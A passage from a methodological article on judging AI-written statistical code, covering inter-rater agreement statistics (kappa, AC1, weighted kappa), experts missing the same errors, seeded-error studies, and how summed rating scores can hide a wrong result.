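where each word stands for the variance of that term. This treats differences between tasks as real differences between programs, which they are from a rater's point of view. The task term also lets the regression compare the three models task by task, which the analysis of totals did not do.

An analysis of several items together should also include terms for the items' averages, for programs being better on some items than others, and for raters being stricter on some items than others. It should also have a term for each combination of program and rater. A large variance for that term would mean that individual raters tended to score particular programs high or low on every item, which is what a halo effect would produce. The code, log and output raters should have separate analyses because they scored different items.

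Scores from 0 to 5 that pile up at both ends don't follow the bell curve that lme4 assumes. Researchers can check the confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data. The resampling has to draw whole tasks, with all their programs and scores, because scores from the same task are related and shouldn't be treated as independent.

Outsiders can't fit any of these regressions to the SAS study because its public scores are averages over raters, and averaging removes the disagreements that an ICC measures. This also affects researchers who use the scores as a target for automatic methods, as Su and Lease did, because the expected correlation between any prediction and the scores can't exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. If the totals had a reliability of 0.75, for example, the ceiling would be about 0.87. The best automatic method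 in Song and colleagues' own test reached a correlation of 0.434. Noise in the ratings alone could explain such a low figure only if the scores' reliability was below 0.2, which seems unlikely, but nobody can check this from the public data.

Publishing the individual scores is not difficult. *Constraints are all you need*, a study of AI-designed web pages, released the scores of all 65 raters for 12 pages on 20 criteria, with an arbitrary code in place of each name. Its supplementary material reports the variance components and an analysis that deals with pseudo-replication. A study of statistical code could release a similar table with one row per score, giving the program, task, language model, item, rater code and position in the rater's sequence. The table should have separate columns for the first score and the score after reconciliation, so readers can see how much of the agreement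 existed before reconciliation.

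## Agreement statistics for pass/fail and ordered ratings

An ICC suits scores that spread along a scale, but many items on a rating form for statistical code require a verdict, such as whether the program modelled the right outcome. Researchers usually summarise agreement on verdicts with percent agreement or a version of kappa. For the same ratings, agreement can look near perfect on one statistic and little better than chance on another.

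### One table and five statistics

Suppose two statisticians independently judge whether each of 100 programs gives the right result.

| | Rater B: pass | Rater B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: pass | 92 | 4 | 96 |
| Rater A: fail | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of programs on which two raters give the same verdict, here (92 + 1)/100 = 93%. With three or more raters, it is the average over all pairs of raters. It can be high even if raters never look at the programs, because raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time.

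The other statistics try to remove this agreement by chance. They share one formula, which Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, sets out:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. The statistics differ in their assumptions about chance agreement.

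| Statistic | Data it suits | Assumption about chance | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any categories, any number of raters | None | 0 | 0.93 |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, the same two throughout | Each rater keeps their own pass rate but ignores the programs | 0.914 | 0.19 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more raters, not necessarily the same for each program | All raters share one pass rate and ignore the programs | 0.914 | 0.19 |
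| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, any type of scale, missing ratings | As for Fleiss' kappa, with a correction for small samples | 0.914 | 0.19 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more raters, unordered categories | Raters guess on some programs and are certain about the rest | 0.086 | 0.92 |

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed his kappa in 1960. Rater A passes 96% of the programs and Rater B passes 95%. If they handed out these verdicts at random, they would both pass a program with probability 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.912 and both fail it with probability 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002. Chance agreement is therefore 0.914, and

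kappa = (0.93 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914) = 0.016 / 0.086 ≈ 0.19.

Fleiss' kappa pools all raters' verdicts before calculating chance agreement. Of the 200 verdicts, 191 (95.5%) are passes, so chance agreement is 0.955² + 0.045² ≈ 0.914. The name "Fleiss' kappa" is misleading, as Klein points out, because Joseph Fleiss extended the older Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Anthony Conger later extended Cohen's kappa to three or more raters, keeping each rater's pass rate separate.

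Krippendorff's alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa when no ratings are missing (0.190 versus 0.186 here). Alpha is more useful when some raters skipped some programs, although a program with only one verdict drops out of the calculation.

The reasoning behind AC1 is different. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that raters don't guess all the time, so a correction for chance should cover only the programs on which at least one of them did. A guess is like the toss of a fair coin, which means that the raters agree on half of those programs. Nobody can observe which verdicts were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the verdicts divide between pass and fail. With a pass rate of 95.5%, the estimate is 4 × 0.955 × 0.045 ≈ 0.17. Chance agreement is half of that, or 0.086, and

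AC1 = (0.93 − 0.086) / (1 − 0.086) ≈ 0.92.

### The kappa paradox

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to tables like this one, in which agreement is high but kappa is low. Kappa is low because passes and failures are unevenly split. If the raters had both passed 46 programs, both failed 47 and disagreed on the same seven, percent agreement would still be 93%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.86. In the original table, agreement could exceed chance by at most 8.6 percentage points, and it exceeded chance by 1.6.

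Feinstein and Cicchetti described a second oddity, in which Cohen's kappa can rise when raters differ more in strictness. If Rater A passed the program and Rater B failed it in all seven disagreements, Cohen's kappa would rise slightly, from 0.186 to 0.208, because less chance agreement is subtracted when the raters' pass rates differ. Fleiss' kappa would stay at 0.186.

Gwet considers the first paradox a defect. This table illustrates the argument with two raters who each judge 95% of the correct programs and 95% of the wrong ones correctly, and whose mistakes are independent. The first three rows come from Gwet's formulas, and the last row follows from the same assumptions.

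| | Half the programs are wrong | 5% are wrong | 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| AC1 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Chance that a program one rater fails is really wrong | 95% | 50% | 28% |

Kappa falls from 0.81 to 0.25 across the three columns, even though the raters are equally skilled in all three. It therefore depends on the programs the raters were given and doesn't measure their skill alone.

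Defenders of kappa reply that it measures something else. *Measuring agreement among several raters* quotes Helena Kraemer and colleagues, who say it is well known that high reliability is very difficult to achieve "in a very homogeneous population".

*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) also gives Gwet's objection that Cohen's and Fleiss' formulas treat every rating as if it were random. The last row of the table supports Kraemer's view. When only 2% of the programs are wrong, nearly three in four of the programs that a rater fails are correct. The raters are as careful as before, but their verdicts separate wrong programs from right ones much less well.

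### What a high AC1 can hide

Vach and Gerke (2023) make the strongest criticism of AC1 in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They show that AC1 subtracts the *disagreement* expected from two unrelated raters with the same pass rate. As passes become more common, this expected disagreement shrinks, so for a given percent agreement, AC1 rises while kappa falls.

In one of their examples, two raters each give a positive verdict in 90% of cases and agree on 80%. This is the lowest agreement possible with those rates, because they never both give a negative verdict on the same case. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

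The 100 programs give a similar result. If the raters had passed programs at random, at the same rates, we would expect an AC1 of about 0.91. If they had kept those rates but never failed the same program, it would have been 0.90. The actual value of 0.92 is barely higher than either. Adding a third rater who passes every program without reading the code would raise percent agreement from 93% to 94.7% and AC1 from 0.92 to 0.94, while Fleiss' kappa would fall from 0.19 to 0.08.

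In Gwet's example of the paradox, two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94.4% of them, yet Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet expects such raters to have high reliability, but all 118 of their agreements are on positive cases. If a negative rating meant that a program was wrong, the raters would never have agreed that a program was wrong.

Gwet's derivation of AC1 also assumes that every rating that isn't a guess is correct. Silent errors violate this assumption, for example when a statistician who has forgotten the SAS default confidently passes a reversed odds ratio.

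Some experimental evidence favours AC1. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen, where the researchers knew the right answers. They assembled the judgements into 384 sessions of 100 pairs and compared each statistic with what they defined as true reliability. When the answers were split 99 to 1, true reliability averaged 0.56, percent agreement 0.69, AC1 0.62 and kappa 0.04. Across all sessions, percent agreement explained 84% of the variation in true reliability, AC1 explained 72% and kappa 31%.

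These results are less relevant to code than they appear. Zhao and colleagues calculated true reliability by subtracting twice the agreement on wrong answers from total agreement, which makes sense if people agree on wrong answers only because they guessed. But two statisticians can agree on a wrong answer because they both overlooked the same default. The measure also counts all agreements equally, so when 99% of the ratings are passes, it mostly reflects agreement on passes.

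*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 also varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, especially in small, uneven samples. This stability is not a strong reason to prefer AC1, however, because with the pass rates in the 100-program table it can't go below 0.90, no matter which programs each rater fails.

### Agreement on passes and on failures

The dispute matters less if researchers report agreement on each verdict separately, as Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended in a companion paper. For each verdict, they double the number of programs on which both raters gave it, and divide by the total number of times that either rater gave it:

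- agreement on passes = 2 × 92 / (96 + 95) ≈ 96%;
- agreement on failures = 2 × 1 / (4 + 5) ≈ 22%.

The second figure means that when one rater fails a program, the other also fails it only about one time in five. The problem is clear even without correcting for chance. If the raters are there to find rare wrong programs, agreement on even a large number of passes can't make up for such low agreement on failures.

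Agreement on failures doesn't show which rater was right. Eight programs received at least one fail verdict, and someone should check all eight against the data, including the seven that only one rater failed. A rule that rejects a program only when both raters fail it would accept those seven.

If the split had been even, with 46 joint passes and 47 joint failures, both category figures would have been about 93%. Readers can therefore use the two figures to see directly whether the raters agree on both verdicts or only on the common one, whereas kappa combines this information into a single number.

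### Items on which nearly everything scores well

The code-quality scores in the SAS study, which averaged 23.5 out of 25, are the kind of data that produce the paradox. When almost every program gets a 5 for readability, raters can agree on nearly all of them without showing that they would recognise an unreadable one.

*Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning* (Xia, Yuruk and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem. Two people used a scale from 0 to 2 to score AI-written feedback on pupils' science answers, and most scores were at or near the top. The raters agreed 97.6% of the time on whether the feedback gave clear guidance for improvement, but kappa for that item was about −0.01. The abstract describes reliability as high and reports a kappa range of 0.66 to 0.88, which excludes this item.

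For five more items, including factual correctness, the paper lists kappa as "not estimable". *ragR* (2026), which presents software for evaluating AI answers, notes that kappa is undefined if both raters give the same label every time. That can explain the two items with 100% agreement. On the other three, agreement was 98.8%, so the raters must have used more than one score and kappa was defined. If one rater gave only top marks, kappa was zero.

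Kappa's instability goes away when scores are spread out. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI-extracted legal reasoning, reports that kappa was unstable on rating scales where one score dominated, but that weighted kappa was 0.91 for a count with well-spread values.

Researchers can get a more informative result by adding weaker programs to the sample, but this changes what the result means. In the earlier example, kappa rises from 0.25 to 0.81 when the share of wrong programs goes from 2% to 50%, with no change in the raters. A kappa from a sample with many errors therefore doesn't apply to everyday work in which errors are rare. As with the ICC, the calculation should leave out programs that crashed.

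### Ordered scores

Ordinary kappa treats a split between 4 and 5 as the same disagreement as a split between 1 and 5. In 1968, Cohen introduced weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when scores are close. Full agreement has a weight of 1, and scores at opposite ends of the scale have a weight of 0. Linear weights fall in proportion to the distance between the scores, so a split between 4 and 5 on a five-point scale has a weight of 0.75. Quadratic weights fall in proportion to the square of that distance, which gives the same split a weight of about 0.94.

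Suppose two raters score ten programs for correctness. They agree on nine, giving five programs a 5, two a 4 and two a 1. On the tenth, Rater A gives a 5 and Rater B gives either a 4 or a 1.

| | Rater B gives 4 | Rater B gives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.98 | 0.71 |

Linear weighted kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between the raters' scores to the average distance expected by chance. If Rater B gives a 4, these distances are 0.1 and 1.46 points, so kappa is 1 − 0.1/1.46 ≈ 0.93. If Rater B gives a 1, they are 0.4 and 1.64, and kappa is 0.76. Quadratic weighted kappa uses squared distances, so it drops further.

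A weighted statistic suits ratings of correctness because it penalizes large disagreements more, and a rater who spots a silent error may well give a program 1 when a rater who missed it gives 5. But the weights depend only on the distance between scores. If a team accepts programs that score 4 or more, a split between 3 and 4 affects the decision but is penalized less than a split between 1 and 3, where both raters would reject the program. The team should also convert the scores to pass or fail and calculate agreement on failures.

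*A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability of multi-observer ordinal data* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2024) recommends linear weights for studies of agreement, together with either percent agreement or the average distance in points. It recommends quadratic weights for studies of reliability, because the result is then nearly the same as an ICC. A paper that reports "weighted kappa" without naming the weights omits important information, because quadratic weights often give a higher value than linear ones.

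### Confidence intervals

All these figures would change with another sample of programs. These approximate 95% confidence intervals use the usual large-sample formulas for the 100 programs, except for agreement on failures. That interval uses an exact method on the eight programs with at least one fail verdict.

| Statistic | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 93% | 88% to 98% |
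| Cohen's kappa | 0.19 | −0.19 to 0.56 |
| AC1 | 0.92 | 0.86 to 0.98 |
| Agreement on failures | 22% | 1% to 69% |

The intervals for kappa and for agreement on failures are wide because both statistics depend on very few programs. If Rater A had also failed one of the four programs that only Rater B failed, kappa would have doubled to 0.37. If Rater A had instead passed the one program that both failed, kappa would have been −0.04. A study of rare errors therefore needs to include enough failures as well as enough programs overall.

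Software can print a standard error that is unsuitable for confidence intervals. According to Vanbelle and colleagues, the standard error from Stata's standard kappa commands is valid only for testing whether kappa is zero. Gwet finds in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that researchers systematically misuse the usual variance formula for Fleiss' kappa. SPSS and an R package had adopted that formula. Most intervals also treat the raters as fixed, so they describe how the same two people would agree on other programs. Klein describes a method for extending the result to other raters, but it needs at least three raters.

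### What "substantial" means

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are called slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and higher values almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics* notes.

The labels depend heavily on the statistic. Agreement on the 100 programs is "slight" according to kappa and "almost perfect" according to AC1. The labels also differ for real data in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, where one pair of raters diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 (moderate) and an AC1 of 0.757 (substantial). Vach and Gerke argue against applying the scale to AC1 at all, and Geijer and colleagues agree.

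The choice of weights can also change how the strength of agreement is labelled. Vanbelle and colleagues reanalysed three experts' classifications of 33 fetal heart traces as normal, suspicious or pathological. Kappa was 0.48 without weights, 0.58 with linear weights and 0.70 with quadratic weights. The first two values are labelled moderate agreement and the third substantial.

Gwet's proposed method for using such scales is stricter and accounts for sampling error. It assigns the highest label that the coefficient reaches with at least 95% probability. The kappa of 0.19 has only about an 84% probability of being above zero, so its label drops from slight to poor. This prevents overconfidence in small studies, but the cutoffs between labels are still arbitrary.

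It is better to base the standard on how the ratings will be used. A team that plans to have one statistician check each program could decide in advance that a second statistician should confirm at least 80% of the failures. The 22% in the example would miss that target, whatever label its kappa or AC1 received.

### Choosing a statistic and reporting it

| Ratings | Main figures | Chance-corrected statistic |
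|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, two raters | Percent agreement, agreement on passes and on failures | Cohen's kappa |
| Pass/fail, the same three or more raters | The same, averaged over pairs | Conger's version of Cohen's kappa |
| Pass/fail, different raters for different programs | The same, averaged over pairs | Fleiss' kappa |
| Some ratings missing | The same, with the number missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
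| Ordered scores | Percent agreement, average distance in points | Linear weighted kappa, or quadratic for reliability |
| Nearly all in one category | All the counts, agreement on the rare category | Kappa, with AC1 beside it if wanted, never AC1 alone |

Health researchers have two established sources of guidance on reporting. The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), published in 2011, have 15 items. COSMIN, an initiative on choosing health measurement instruments, has a tool for judging the risk of bias in reliability studies. Pittelkow and colleagues are reviewing the literature for a combined GRRAS-COSMIN guideline.

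Some planning has to happen before anyone rates a program. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* recommends deciding early whether a study will measure agreement or reliability, and which population of raters it should represent. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* warns that researchers can bias a test set by selecting only high-quality cases. In a study of code, those would be clean, typical programs.

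Adapted to statistical code, the minimum for a report is:

- how the researchers chose the programs, how many ran, and how many each rater failed;
- who the raters were, what training they had and what materials they saw;
- whether they scored independently, and whether the figures use the scores from before any discussion;
- the full table of counts for each item, including missing and "cannot tell" answers;
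- percent agreement, and agreement on each category;
- the exact name of any chance-corrected statistic, its weights, and its confidence interval with the method used.

The table of counts is the most valuable of these because readers can calculate every other statistic from it. They might want to do so because reported statistics can change. *Comparative Evaluation of a New Autonomous AI Agent Versus Frontier LLMs*, a study of AI-written information sheets on children's diseases, previously reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 but has removed it and now gives an ICC of 0.236 for a single rater.

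## Errors that agreeing experts miss

A panel can score perfectly on kappa and every other agreement statistic and still pass most of the wrong programs.

In a hypothetical example, three statisticians separately review 100 programs that all run cleanly, 20 of which contain a silent error. All three flag the same 6 wrong programs and pass the other 94. Kappa is 1, and agreement on failures is 100%. But the raters caught only 6 of the 20 wrong programs, so their sensitivity (the share of wrong programs they flag) is 30%. Of the 94 programs they passed, 14 are wrong, so approval by all three experts lowers the chance that a program is wrong only from 20% to about 15%.

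### Why raters miss the same errors

People with similar training tend to check the same things and skip the same things. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested this with candidates for research jobs at the World Bank, who analysed data from an invented trial of a teaching programme. The data deliberately included test scores of 99, which the data dictionary defined as missing. Anyone who left the 99s in the regression got a statistically significant effect of about 0.15 standard deviations in one state and −0.16 in another, although the true effect was close to zero in both.

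Among candidates who had shown they could run a regression, only 7.8% noticed the problem when the false effect was positive, as earlier trials had led them to expect. The rest made the same mistake or failed to get an answer. At that rate, a random panel of ten candidates would have a 44% chance of including nobody who noticed.

Candidates were hardly more likely to notice the error when the result was surprising. When the false effect was negative, contradicting all six trials they had just read about, 8.8% noticed, and the difference was not significant. A more precise estimate, which also used the candidates' next answer, put the difference at 1.4 percentage points (p = 0.051). This experiment gives little support to analysts who hope that a reversed odds ratio will look odd enough for someone to catch it. However, the candidates were checking their own work during a job application,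 and a rater whose task is to find faults in someone else's program would probably do better.

Raters can also adopt a mistake from the program they are checking. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, gave 22 professional analysts a selection of ten AI-written analyses, eight with real errors and two without. One task was to find how many of the items bought in November were returned. The AI counted units, but the question was about distinct products. One analyst checked the original data by hand but relied on the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like. The result matched that expectation, and the analyst accepted it. If three raters all start from the program's explanation, they agree partly because they are all relying on the program.

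### Majority votes and single objections

Now suppose that the raters' misses are unrelated. Each rater has a 0.3 chance of catching any silent error, whatever the other two do. The chance that at least two of them catch it is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216,

and the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657.

Three raters deciding by majority vote therefore find about 4 of the 20 errors, fewer than a single rater would find alone. Majority voting improves detection only when each rater catches more than half of the errors. Below that level, a rater who spots an error is often outvoted. If one objection is enough to flag a program, the same three raters find about 13.

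Agreement statistics would rank the two panels in the wrong order. Even if the independent raters never flagged a correct program, kappa between any two of them would be only about 0.26. The raters on the panel with a kappa of 1 found 6 errors, and they could not have found more under any rule for combining their ratings because they all found the same ones.

The "any rater" rule brings more false alarms, which are correct programs that raters flag as wrong. Suppose each rater also flags 5% of the 80 correct programs, again independently. These are the expected results:

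| Rule for flagging a program | Silent errors flagged, of 20 | Correct programs flagged, of 80 | Share of passed programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater working alone | 6.0 | 4.0 | 15.6% |
| At least two of three raters | 4.3 | 0.6 | 16.5% |
| Any of three raters | 13.1 | 11.4 | 9.1% |

Almost half of the programs that the last rule flags are fine. The rule is still reasonable if a flag means that someone checks the result, since that person has 25 programs to check instead of 100, but it would be a poor rule for rejecting programs outright. The share of flagged programs that are fine also grows as errors become rarer, as it does for a single rater.

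False alarms can be much more common than 5%. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, Zhou (2026) planted 65 defects in software for analysing X-ray observations. Automatic checks stopped 18 of them, and a language model that reviewed the code caught 46 of the remaining 47, a sensitivity of 98%. But the model also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes, a false-alarm rate of 58%, which Zhou would not have found by testing it only on defective code.

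The errors that real experts miss probably overlap more than chance would predict, but not completely. There is related evidence from software engineering, where some safety-critical systems run several separately written versions of a program and take a majority vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions, written by students working independently, on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

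A second reader seems to add more in peer review. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers, most of them in *Nature Communications*. Only about a quarter of one human reviewer's criticisms matched one in a second reviewer's report. Collecting every criticism would therefore yield many more than keeping only those that two reviewers shared. However, reviewers choose what to write about, so a reviewer who didn't mention a problem may still have seen it.

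Human reviewers of the same paper in that study also missed some of the same problems. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing that any human reviewer of the paper had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct. Those judgements are uncertain too, because when two scientists assessed the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time, but kappa was only 0.28.

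### Experts looking for known errors in real code

No one appears to have published an experiment that planted silent errors in statistical programs and counted how many of them statisticians found. The closest study used errors already present in the code for published social science articles. For *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) recruited 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, and divided them into 103 teams. Each team had seven hours with an article, its data and its Stata or R code. The organisers already knew of errors in the code that had not been made public, including faulty merges of datasets, wrongly defined variables, and standard errors that didn't match the article's description.

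On average, the teams missed 85% of the known errors. Teams that had to work through ChatGPT did worst, though they used 2024 models that are now well out of date. The paper's regression implies that teams without AI help missed about 78%. Assuming a sensitivity of 30% is therefore not pessimistic, especially since each team had about three people who could pool their findings. False alarms were fairly rare, at 0.68 per team.

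The teams may have found fewer errors because they also had to reproduce results and propose further analyses in the same seven hours, and they got no reward for finding more errors. However, the organisers could only count errors they knew about, so the true sensitivity was even lower if the code contained errors that both they and the teams missed.

### What six reviewers missed in time-series projects

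A study at the University of Michigan shows that reviewers can miss serious faults even when they have just taken a course on the method. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) re-examined 72 group projects by graduate students in a time series course. The projects used partially observed Markov process models, which describe something hidden, such as the number of people infected, through imperfect data, such as reported cases. About five other students had reviewed each project with access to the report and the code. The instructor then assessed their reviews, added comments and published a combined version. Lee and colleagues ran four AI reviewers on the same projects, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different instructions.

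The AI reviewers reported faults in code that ran but that the human reviews did not mention. In one epidemic model, the number of people losing immunity should have depended on the number recovered, but the code used the number currently infected. All four AI reviewers noticed this. In another project, the students wrote new code to add immigration to their model but never rebuilt the model with it. Their results "with immigration" almost certainly came from the old version, which made the comparison between the two models meaningless. Only the AI reviewer without special instructions found this error.

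The human reviewers raised 271 points that all four AI reviewers missed, 77 of them about the interpretation of results. One group got a flat likelihood curve, meaning that very different values of a parameter fitted the data about equally well. The group blamed its algorithm or the shape of the likelihood surface, but a reviewer recognised that the data might contain too little information to estimate the parameter. Another reviewer looked up a strange spike in Covid cases in Georgia, which the code alone could not explain, and found a news report that about 12,000 of the cases came from one facility clearing a backlog.

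These findings depend on AI agents' decisions about which AI and human comments described the same problem. Two of the paper's authors checked the proposed matches for 20 randomly chosen projects and judged 75% of them clear, 18% disputable and 7% wrong. They did not check the comments that the agents had left unmatched, so some points counted as AI-only may also appear in the human comments.

The study itself confirmed faults in the code for only a handful of case studies. The AI reviewer without special instructions raised about six or seven major points per project that no human had raised, and nobody has established how many of them are right. In one case study, the AI reviewers correctly objected that a group had mislabelled a rough plot as a profile likelihood, but they exaggerated how much it mattered. The study therefore shows that a panel of six can miss serious faults, but not how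 often this happens.

Experts who agree probably miss the same errors out of habit. Lee and colleagues note that human reviewers typically don't read and run source code, even when they have it. If six people all judge a project mainly from its report, a seventh who works the same way will add little. It would be more useful to have one reviewer run the code and another trace the data back to its source. Raters with different tasks will agree less often, but they are less likely to miss the same errors.

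### Lay users are a separate question

People who can't read code increasingly use AI to analyse data, but we can learn little about statisticians from studying them. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, recruited marketing and sales staff and excluded anyone with professional experience in programming or data science. Ten people assessed eight AI-written analyses of a television maker's sales. They saw a plain-language explanation of each analysis but no code. The researchers warned them on every task that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to the three who did best.

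Participants did not consistently detect any of the flaws, and they all missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. In one task, the AI had to estimate sales for prices between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, which five of the ten participants noticed. In another, the AI looked for ways to maximise sales but never considered spending more on advertising than the company had spent before. Nobody objected, although noticing the problem required no technical knowledge. Most participants also failed to notice that an analysis of sales peaks ignored holidays, a subject on which they were the experts.

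A second survey, with 18 participants, used new AI responses with explanations in numbered steps. Eight of the nine people who saw this version of the pricing task noticed the flaw. When the explanation also listed alternative methods for each step, only four of nine did. These groups are too small for firm conclusions about the effect of presentation. No statisticians took part, so the surveys can't show how much expertise would have helped. They also can't give a false-alarm rate for sound analyses, because every analysis contained at least one flaw. Some objections were certainly mistaken, such as one participant's complaint that a model should be tested on more data than it was built on.

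### How to plant errors in a rating study

Researchers can measure sensitivity directly by planting known faults, or seeded errors, in some of the programs that raters score. They can choose the types of error from the same audits that inform the rating form, but some of the planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI review systems. The systems found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the set harder by deleting information as well as changing it. In the final version, the best system found 71 errors and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were deletions. In a SAS program, the equivalent might be a missing `class` line or filter.

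Some planted errors should require knowledge of the subject to catch. In a small test of AI code reviewers, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) used faults that broke a field's conventions, such as dividing an insurance premium by 365 days when the rules call for the actual length of the year. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the fault and the reviewer, so an average would depend mostly on which faults the researchers chose.

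Each test program should contain one planted error, made by changing one thing in a program whose result someone has already verified. Deleting `(event='1')` from the chemical-leak program, for instance, turns an odds ratio of 2.0 into 0.5. The altered program is suitable only if it runs with a clean log and its new result would change a reader's conclusion. Raters should have to say what is wrong with any program they flag, because a rater who flags the chemical-leak program for its variable names has not detected the reversed odds ratio.

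The faulty programs then go into a larger batch with sound ones. Some of the sound programs should be unusual, such as one that uses `descending` instead of naming the event, because unfamiliar but correct code is a likely source of false alarms. No rater should see both the sound and the faulty version of the same program. Raters can be told that the batch contains planted errors, but not how many.

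The proportion of faulty programs can affect how well raters find errors. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Raters who find an error in every second program may stay more alert than they would at work, so testing them on such a batch could make them seem better at catching errors than they are.

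Afterwards, researchers calculate sensitivity for each type of error, the false-alarm rate for the sound programs, and agreement for both. Here is an invented example with three raters and 60 programs:

| Planted error | Programs | Flagged by the average rater | Flagged by at least two | Flagged by any rater | Agreement between pairs of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed outcome | 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
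| Wrong rows | 10 | 30% | 20% | 70% | 53% |
| Rows duplicated by a join | 10 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 87% |
| None (sound program) | 30 | 7% | 0% | 20% | 87% |

Pairs of raters agree on 83% of the programs overall, but the results differ across three types of error. All three raters miss the same nine reversed outcomes, so their agreement on this type is perfect. Adding similar raters would not help catch these errors, but adding an item to the rating form might. Raters agree poorly on wrong rows, but together they find most of these errors, so the team should follow up on every objection. One rater is enough to catch duplicated rows.

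Ten programs per error type can show a pattern but are too few to measure it precisely. If a rater finds 3 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 7% to 65%. With 15 of 50, it still runs from 18% to 45%. Adding raters for the same ten programs narrows the interval less than it might seem to, because some of those programs may be hard for everyone.

The planted programs don't count towards the language model's score, but they help to interpret it. Suppose raters flag 6 of the model's own programs for a certain type of error, a check confirms all 6, and the same raters found 30% of the planted errors of that type. The model's programs then probably contain about 6 / 0.3 = 20 such errors, including 14 that the raters missed. Litvak suggests a correction of this kind for estimating how common errors are in published papers. The correction works only if the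 planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. It also fails for any type of error that nobody detects, because the calculation would divide zero by zero.

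## Combining item scores without hiding a wrong result

Even when raters catch a silent error, the combined score can still hide it. Most rating studies add or average the item scores, so high marks on some items make up for low marks on others (compensatory scoring). This works when the items matter about equally, but tidy code can't make up for an odds ratio in the wrong direction.

### Two programs on the 50-point form

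On the SAS form, only item 8 directly measures whether the output is correct, while three items (5, 9 and 10) give points for brevity or a lack of repetition. A program can get the lowest mark on item 8 and still total 46 out of 50.

Compare Program B from the chemical-leak study, with its inverted odds ratio, and a new Program E, which has the right analysis but misspells the dataset's name:

```
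proc logistic data=studdy;
   model Y(event='1') = Exposure;
run;
```

SAS finds no dataset called "studdy" and stops. These are illustrative scores from raters who noticed both faults:

| Item | Program B: inverted odds ratio | Program E: misspelt dataset name |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Procedure and model structure | 5 | 5 |
| 2. Dataset and variable names | 5 | 2 |
| 3. Model and output options | 2 | 5 |
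| 4. Readability | 5 | 5 |
| 5. Concise code | 5 | 5 |
| 6–7. Clean log | 10 | 0 |
| 8. Necessary and correct output | 1 | 0 |
| 9. Clear and relevant output | 4 | 0 |
| 10. No redundant output | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **42** | **22** |

Both programs get 22 points for code. Program B gets another 10 for running cleanly and 10 for its output, most of them for presentation. Program E gets no more points because it crashed without producing any output.

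For many users this ranking is backwards. Anyone who runs Program E sees an error message identifying the missing dataset, and can delete one letter to get a correct analysis that scores 50 points. A user of Program B sees a normal table and may report that a harmful exposure protects people. The total would be a fair guide only for a user who could spot the inversion as easily as the crash.

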